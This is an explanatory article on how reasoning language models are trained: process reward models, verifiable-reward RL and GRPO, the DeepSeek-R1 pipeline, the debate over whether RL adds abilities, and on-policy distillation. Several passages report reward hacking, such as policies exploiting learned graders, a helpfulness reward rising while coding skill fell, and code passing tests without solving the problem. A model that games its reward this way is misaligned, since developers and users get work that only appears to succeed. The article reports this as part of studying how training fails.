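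Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describe this as a confusion between two kinds of model. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, but training on Monte Carlo labels produces a value model, which predicts future success, like the value function in PPO. The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. Each Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance of a right final answer, so multiplying them counts the same chance of failure repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on these labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or model judges.

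Monte Carlo labels also lack some of the advantages originally claimed for process supervision. They still help with credit assignment, because they show roughly where a solution started to fail. But they require a known answer, so they can't be used for the slow tasks that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind. They also reward any step that tends to lead to the right answer, even if a person wouldn't endorse it.

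### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress* (2025), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues accept that these are estimates of future success, but they reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose the chance is 50% before a step. A step that only restates the problem leaves the chance unchanged and earns 0, a useful step that raises it to 80% earns 0.3, and a mistake that lowers it to 10% earns −0.4. A plain Monte Carlo label would give the restatement 0.5, or more if an earlier step had been especially good. Setlur and colleagues measure these chances with a separate model, called the prover, rather than the policy being trained.

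Rewarding progress is different from rewarding correctness. A progress reward gives little to a true but useless statement, which a process reward model trained only on correctness would approve. It can also reward a false statement that happens to make the right answer more likely.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) connects the idea to the product of step scores. Its model estimates h, the probability that a step puts the solution beyond recovery, given that the earlier steps did not. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is also the change in the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. If the three scores in the earlier example are values of 1 − h, the rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.92. They add up to −0.99, the logarithm of the whole solution's score of 0.37. The highest possible reward is zero, so a brilliant step cannot receive more than a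 routine step that carries no risk.

The method helped more when it guided solutions as the policy wrote them than when it chose among finished ones. When it chose from 32 solutions that Qwen2.5-3B wrote for each MATH problem, it scored 56.6%, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary PRM. When the reward models picked which partial solutions Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B should continue, starting from 100 candidates, the method scored 63.0% and the ordinary PRM scored 58.0%.

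### Labels without people or repeated attempts

A language model can also judge each step directly. This doesn't require a known answer, and the label depends on the step itself instead of what follows it. But the labels are only as accurate as the judge, and a judge that misses the same kinds of errors as the policy will mark those errors as correct.

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, get exact labels by switching to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Given the rules, a planning program can find the shortest solution from any position. An impossible move gets 0, a legal move into a dead end 0.25, a move that requires backtracking 0.5, any other legal but suboptimal move 0.75, and an optimal move 1. Unlike a yes-or-no label, this scale separates impossible steps from legal but unhelpful ones. Pisano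 and Navigli produced almost a million labeled steps from 11 kinds of puzzle. Adding them to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data improved PRMs, especially on reasoning outside mathematics. The labeling method works only for problems with formal rules, but the improvement elsewhere suggests that some of what a PRM learns from puzzles carries over to other problems.

A PRM can learn to score steps from final answers alone. One approach, adapted from DPO, trains a model on whether answers are right, then scores each step by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model is. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object that adding up such scores gives every step equal credit, even though a single error can ruin a solution.

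Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step. Their process reward model (PRM) estimates, after each step, the probability that an error has already occurred. When they trained it the obvious way, by taking the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution and matching it to whether the answer was wrong, the PRM soon turned into an outcome reward model (ORM). Any error has already happened by the end of a solution, so the PRM could predict well from the last position alone, and it gave the same meaningless value everywhere else.

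Their remedy is a weighted average in which more suspicious positions count for more:

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the error probability after step t, and α controls how evenly the weights spread. Suppose the probabilities are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60. With α at 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the last position, and the prediction is 0.60, the same as the maximum. With α at 1, the weights are about 0.26, 0.27 and 0.47, and the prediction is 0.30. The early positions now receive some of the PRM's training signal too. If α is too high, though, training raises the predicted error probability at sound steps because of errors that come later.

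Jia and colleagues trained PRMs on solutions from Math-Shepherd's dataset and tested how well they located errors. Their method scored 40.2 out of 100, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels and 30.8 for OmegaPRM's method. They chose α on one of the test's four parts, which slightly favours their method. They say it still lags behind PRMs trained on human labels.

In another experiment, a PRM was trained on solutions from PRM800K, using only whether human labelers had found an error anywhere in each one. With the best α, it nearly matched a PRM trained on all the step labels. This suggests that much of the gap comes from solutions that reach right answers through flawed reasoning, which an answer check wrongly counts as correct. If so, a reliable label for the whole solution could replace many of the step labels, although someone would still have to read the reasoning to assign it.

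### How well do step graders find errors?

These experiments tested graders on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. A grader has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. A grader that approves everything is right about all of the correct solutions but none of the flawed ones, so it scores 0.

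Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They then tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection across seven sets of problems:

| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, data from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
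| Model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The best-controlled comparison is between the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge's labels on the Qwen team's data, because both cover the same solutions. The human labels came from different solutions, but the PRM trained on them was the best at finding errors and needed the fewest samples. On the hardest problems, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels approved only 54% of fully correct solutions, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This would happen if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from correct steps.

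The best-of-8 results vary much less. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests, but the other three ranked in the opposite order on best-of-8. None of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is a misleading test of a step grader because the policy often reaches right answers by flawed reasoning, particularly on hard problems. A good PRM gives those solutions low scores, so it may reject a right answer that a lax PRM would keep. Several publicly available PRMs had in effect become ORMs, giving their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

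To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo estimate and the model judge agreed on the location of the error. This consensus filtering removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better on filtered data, possibly because soft labels give many correct steps less than full credit. The final PRMs, trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Even the larger one caught the error in only 58% of the ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a flawed step.

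### The bias towards approval

PRMs pass wrong steps more readily than they fail correct ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of solutions are correct, but 73.1% of steps are, because a failed solution usually contains several sound steps before its first error. A PRM could therefore be right about most steps by approving all of them. When Agrawal and colleagues tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRMBench, a benchmark for judging individual steps, the model failed only 4% of correct steps but passed 69% of wrong ones.

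These two kinds of mistake have different effects on best-of-N. Suppose a grader only passes or fails whole solutions, and the policy picks at random among those that pass. If a fraction p of the policy's solutions are correct, and the grader passes every correct one and a fraction a of the wrong ones, then with many samples the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

p / [p + (1 − p)a]

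If p is 0.2 and the grader passes half of all wrong solutions, the limit is one in three, however many solutions the policy samples. If it passes a quarter of them, the limit is one in two. A grader that fails half of the correct solutions but never passes a wrong one has no such limit, though it needs more samples. Real PRMs give graded scores and can rank the solutions that pass, so the formula shows why false approvals are harmful but not exactly how harmful they are.

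Agrawal and colleagues therefore train the PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one wrong, with the same Bradley–Terry loss that RLHF uses for whole responses. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs, and the researchers created more by using later steps from the same solution as the wrong options. Training this way, with harder pairs introduced gradually, cut the share of wrong steps the PRM accepted from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. A small model trained by RL with the new PRM as the reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM, but did slightly worse on olympiad problems.

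The added pairs label a later step as wrong because it comes too early, even if it is true and follows from the work so far. This may teach the PRM to catch unsupported leaps, but also to penalize a capable policy for skipping steps it doesn't need.

### Graders that reason first

The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step before judging it. Writing the critique lets the PRM redo a calculation or test a claim first, but requires generating much more text. The score is often the probability that the PRM then answers "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the step is correct.

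Some evidence for this approach comes from models that weren't specially trained to grade steps. Zhang and colleagues asked o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, to find the errors in ProcessBench. It scored 87.9, well above both their best PRM and GPT-4o (61.9). Those models differ in more than whether they reason at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning.

Results for smaller graders trained to write critiques are less encouraging. In Agrawal and colleagues' PRMBench results, the Qwen team's PRM caught 31% of wrong steps and approved 95% of correct ones. ThinkPRM-7B caught more wrong steps (51%) but approved fewer correct ones (83%), as did GenPRM-7B (74% and 52%). Both had lower overall scores than the Qwen team's PRM.

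## The case for rewarding only results that can be checked

A PRM is a trained model, so it makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it can learn to exploit them. Some developers therefore avoid learned graders wherever they can. They leave the reasoning unsupervised and compute the reward with a short program.

Such a program takes very little compute to run and, unlike human labelers, always scores the same answer the same way. It is also harder to exploit than a learned grader, because length and a confident tone don't affect a program that compares one number with another. A coding model may still find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

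Advocates also expect rewarding only checkable results to improve reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argue that human-written solutions limit a model. These solutions often leave out the writer's checks and second thoughts, so a model trained to copy them gets few examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. A reward for the answer alone doesn't restrict the method, so the model may find one that no person would have demonstrated. Leike and colleagues used Move 37 to make a similar argument, but expected people to judge the outcomes.

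The approach works only where a checker exists. Yang and colleagues point out that people still influence the training through the answer or test suite attached to each problem. Many tasks have neither. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

A checker can also take work to build. The programming-contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their original tests, so Guo and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate test cases. They used correct submissions to remove invalid cases, then kept the cases that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

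### From answer keys to RLVR

In 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K with their paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled many solutions to each problem from the policy, marked each one by checking its final answer against the answer key, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. On new problems, the policy wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one. The verifier was an outcome reward model (ORM) used for best-of-N, and the policy did not train on its scores.

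OpenAI's o1 brought RL on reasoning to wide attention in September 2024. OpenAI said RL had taught the model to use its chain of thought better, but did not publish the training method. A version from that December scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, whose developers, including Lambert, coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). They used RLVR as a final stage after SFT and DPO, training on math problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. In January 2025, DeepSeek made RLVR the main source of its model's reasoning ability.

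### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's researchers had introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO needs a value function, usually a network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same question several times and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the responses in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the 4 right responses more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely.

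Unusual results have more influence. If only 1 response in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, while each wrong response gets about −0.26. If 15 are right, the one wrong response gets about −3.87.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it does little to solve the credit assignment problem. If the flawed shirt solution is among the four that end on $25, its false line "25% of 40 is 15" also gets +1.73. Advocates rely on training with many problems to correct this, since a bad habit that helps on one problem should fail on others.

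If all 16 responses are wrong, or all 16 are right, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore often learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer (0.99¹⁶).

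Guo and colleagues dropped the value function partly to save memory and computing, and partly because it has to predict the final reward from a partial response. That is especially hard when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage there was mainly convenience, along with the savings in memory and computing.

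### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek first tested the approach without SFT, because Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The prompt asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another, but did not say how to reason. A program gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for use of the required format.

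At each training step, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts, a method known as self-consistency, raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Some of these problems may have appeared in the pretraining data. The researchers removed texts that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million mathematical texts, but paraphrases could have remained. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad, which is a more reliable test because it took place after the base model's data cutoff.

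The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward directly favoured length. The policy increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through one algebra problem, it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped afterwards, so the higher limit may account for part of this change. Word counts also can't show how often the rechecking fixed an error.

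The results depended heavily on the base model. At first, RL produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. However, a long RL run later raised the AIME score of Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model, to 22.3%. That model came out before o1, so it could not have learned its long reasoning from o1's outputs.

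### Why DeepSeek rejected learned graders

Guo and colleagues used no learned reward models for these reasoning tasks. They had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL, and retraining them to keep up would have required more computing and complicated the process. They did accept a language model as a checker when it only compared a short answer with a known correct one. That task is much narrower than judging a solution, and they found the checker resistant to hacking.

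A supplement to the paper describes an unsuccessful attempt to use a process reward model (PRM). It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. Models could label steps poorly, and human labeling didn't scale. Using a PRM as the reward also led to reward hacking. The supplement reports that PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

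Guo and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the value model that guided the search was hard to train. They stress that their failures with PRMs and tree search don't prove that either approach is unworkable. They report no scores for the PRM experiments, so their account is useful as a capable team's experience but doesn't show how large the difference was.

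### From R1-Zero to DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero was a poor assistant because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and because it was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek-R1's training therefore brought back examples and preferences, the older training signals.

The researchers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had them rewritten in a more conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. They then ran RL on checkable problems, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. When they tested this reward separately on a smaller model, it made the text's language more consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

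Next, they sampled solutions from the improved policy and kept the correct ones. They fine-tuned the base model again on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. A final RL stage combined checkable rewards with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues report percentage scores for each version:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Format instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
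|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After first SFT | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After second SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The finished model follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored lower on two reasoning tests, on GPQA and on the Chinese olympiad (78.8%, compared with 88.1%). This fits the claim that human-friendly reasoning can limit a model's performance, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

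The helpfulness reward came from other models' judgements. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of responses, judging each pair four times with the order randomized. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

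Those last steps probably explain much of the jump on AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6. But a language model also scores that test, so some of the gain may reflect biases shared by the models used for scoring in training and in the test. Human votes offer some reassurance. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, in a ranking of user votes that corrects for style.

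### The growth of RL computing

By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 0.14 million GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain its base model. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero cost about $202,000 to train, and the later stages cost another $92,000.

Some developers now use more compute for RL than for pretraining. For Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, RL took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than 1.7 times the pretraining total, and the policy generated over 100 million responses. For Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, Lambert puts the ratio at about 4, based on his estimate of the number of GPUs used in pretraining. The ratio is high partly because pretraining took less than three days. RL for Inkling 2 Small took about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's, while Beam's took about 50 times as many, on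 newer and faster chips.

GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the computation, because much of RL's time goes into generating responses, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does.

Developers are willing to pay for the computing because performance has kept improving. Microsoft AI (2026) describes an RL recipe with sustained log-linear improvement, meaning that performance rises by roughly the same amount each time computing is multiplied by a given factor. Its model MAI-Thinking-1, trained without copying outputs from other companies' models, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

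### Does RL add abilities?

A rising score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is

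1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems the model can solve at all, given many chances.

Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

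This can happen when RL makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. RL raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61%, because all 256 attempts at the second problem now usually fail.

With so many attempts, a model might guess some of the answers, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

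On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the RL-trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical ones, although this test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason. By contrast, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces raised pass@k at every k they tested.

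### Replies to the pass@k argument

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reply that better odds on single steps can amount to a new ability on long problems. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it completes all five about 17% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The success rate on the long problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps. But some skills got worse during training, including some of the single operations.

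The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. In the five-step example, the original model would find a solution within 128 attempts 27% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 92% of the time, so Yue and colleagues would usually say that it could already solve the problem. Wang and colleagues say a model can't solve a problem if it succeeds on fewer than about 2.3% of attempts, because that is roughly the highest success rate statistically compatible with 128 failures in a row.

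Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question what a fall in pass@k can prove. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it shifts the model further towards the solutions it already produces most often and may harm its performance on other problems. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems) instead of 5 raised average accuracy on two harder sets of problems only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

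Despite the overall fall, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training. However, the trained model no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it would have given no signal on these problems. Chen and colleagues instead scored each failure −1 without subtracting the average, which lowered the probability of the wrong responses and left more probability for other responses.

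A refined version of this method reached a pass@256 of 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The test has 30 problems, so these gaps are three and five problems. The method also lost a little accuracy on single attempts. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

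Before each of three rounds of RL, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at or beyond the limit of what the weaker model could solve. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that a few demonstrations can make RL more productive, and it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view that new ways of reasoning may have to come from outside the model.

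Later experiments with ordinary RLVR gave conflicting results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, on GSM8K at 13 checkpoints during training. They found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but they still interpret this as sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. By Yue and colleagues' measure, it would count as a small expansion.

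Evidence from models' internal activity is also mixed. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity, and these worked no better late in the model's training than early on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end. The experiments measured different things, so both results could be right.

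*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but suggests a plausible middle position, in which RL mostly sharpens skills on problems the base model can already solve and may add new skills near the limit of its competence. GRPO's formula is consistent with this, because the policy can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. As the policy improves, it may start to learn from problems that once gave no signal.

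The dispute matters less if the goal is reliability. A person who asks a question once benefits if the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 60%, whether or not the ability is new. A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can pick out the right answer from 256 attempts, which usually requires a checker. But not all of the gain in accuracy reflects better reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the marking program accepted any boxed expression in the response as the answer, so short RL runs partly teach models to present answers in the expected form.

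We can learn little from these experiments about the largest RL runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually make a model surpass its base model, and their models received far less RL than Beam did. Comparing a model with its base is also becoming harder because developers now include reasoning traces in the later part of pretraining. Lambert doubts that a base model with little chain-of-thought ability still exists. Even DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of the reasoning that RL brings out of a base model may have come from earlier models.

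## Reasoning traces: copy them, grade them or leave them alone?

When a program rewards only the final answer, nobody specifies what the reasoning trace should contain. But developers can also use traces as training text, and people or other models can read them for signs of misbehaviour. Some researchers want models to copy good traces, some want to shape what a model reasons about, and others want graders to ignore the trace during RL so that it stays informative.

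### Copying traces that worked

People wrote the earliest traces used for training. GSM8K includes a written solution to every problem, and Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned on those solutions. But such solutions are slow to write, and most datasets contain only answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the model a few worked examples and has it write reasoning and an answer for each question. It keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer and fine-tunes the original model on it. The improved model then writes the reasoning for the next round, and the cycle repeats.

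A model learns nothing this way from questions it always gets wrong. STaR therefore shows it the correct answer to those questions, asks for reasoning that leads there, and removes the answer from the prompt before training. With this step, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. When fine-tuned on answers alone, GPT-J scored 60.0% and GPT-3, which is roughly 30 times larger, scored 73.0%.

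STaR is close to RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it too would reinforce the flawed shirt solution. Showing the model the answer also puts unfaithful traces in the training data, because the resulting reasoning depends on a hint that it doesn't mention.

Distillation trains a model, the student, on traces from a stronger model, the teacher, instead of on its own. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 this way, compared with 47.0% after large-scale RL on the same base model. Training the student by distillation also took much less compute, though only because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher.

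A small number of traces can be enough to improve a model's reasoning. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a Google model's traces for these questions took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the model trained on the full set solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000, and the model trained on the random 1,000 solved four fewer. The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from 1,000 examples. More likely, it learned to make longer and more careful attempts using mathematics it had already learned.

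Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites evidence that students may copy a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. It also raises a problem that Stiennon and colleagues saw in imitation generally: the student never practises recovering from its own early mistakes. A trace of thousands of tokens leaves plenty of room for such mistakes.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student write the traces. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's text and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the reward for token yₜ as

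rₜ = log [π_T(yₜ) / π(yₜ)]

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's, both given the question and everything the student has written so far. The reward is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and negative if it finds it less likely.

Suppose the student has written "25% of 40 is" and gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. If the student writes "10", the reward is log(0.95/0.6), or about +0.46. If it writes "15", the reward is log(0.05/0.4), or about −2.08. The average reward, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.46 − 0.4 × 2.08, or about −0.56. Without the minus sign, this is the reverse KL divergence between the two models at that position. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

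The penalty tends to fall where the reasoning goes wrong. Once the student has written that the discount is $15, "25" follows as the sale price, and the teacher may assign it as high a probability as the student does. Thinking Machines observed this with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

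Like a process reward model (PRM), this method gives feedback throughout the solution, but it scores each step by how likely the teacher would be to write it, not by whether it is correct. Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" in the sense that a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. But the score can still be wrong. A student can be rewarded for a plausible mistake that the teacher is likely to make, or penalized for a correct method that the teacher rarely uses.

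The main attraction is cost. Thinking Machines reproduces figures from Alibaba's Qwen team for a small Qwen3 model that had already learned from a teacher's traces:

| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend line, the researchers estimate that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the examples already existed. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, Qwen3-8B. The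 teacher was the finished version of the student's own base model, so the student was mostly recovering abilities that earlier training had produced in a model of the same size.

### Merging specialists

In 2026, developers began to use on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. They train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and conversation, then have a single student learn from all of them. The student answers a question, and the specialist for that subject scores the tokens in the answer. Lambert traces this multi-teacher version to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the models later trained this way.

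*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student with more than ten teachers. According to the report, this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging specialists' weights or running RL on every kind of task at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two teachers, one an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation. Reflection AI could train and evaluate them independently before merging them.

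These recipes differ in how much information they use from each teacher. DeepSeek and Reflection AI compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the shirt example, that gives the average of −0.56 each time, whereas scoring only the token the student wrote gives either +0.46 or −2.08. DeepSeek found that the full comparison made training more stable. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the probability of the token the student wrote, which requires much less data from its seven teachers. Its student writes just one response per prompt because, unlike in GRPO, the reward doesn't depend on comparing responses.

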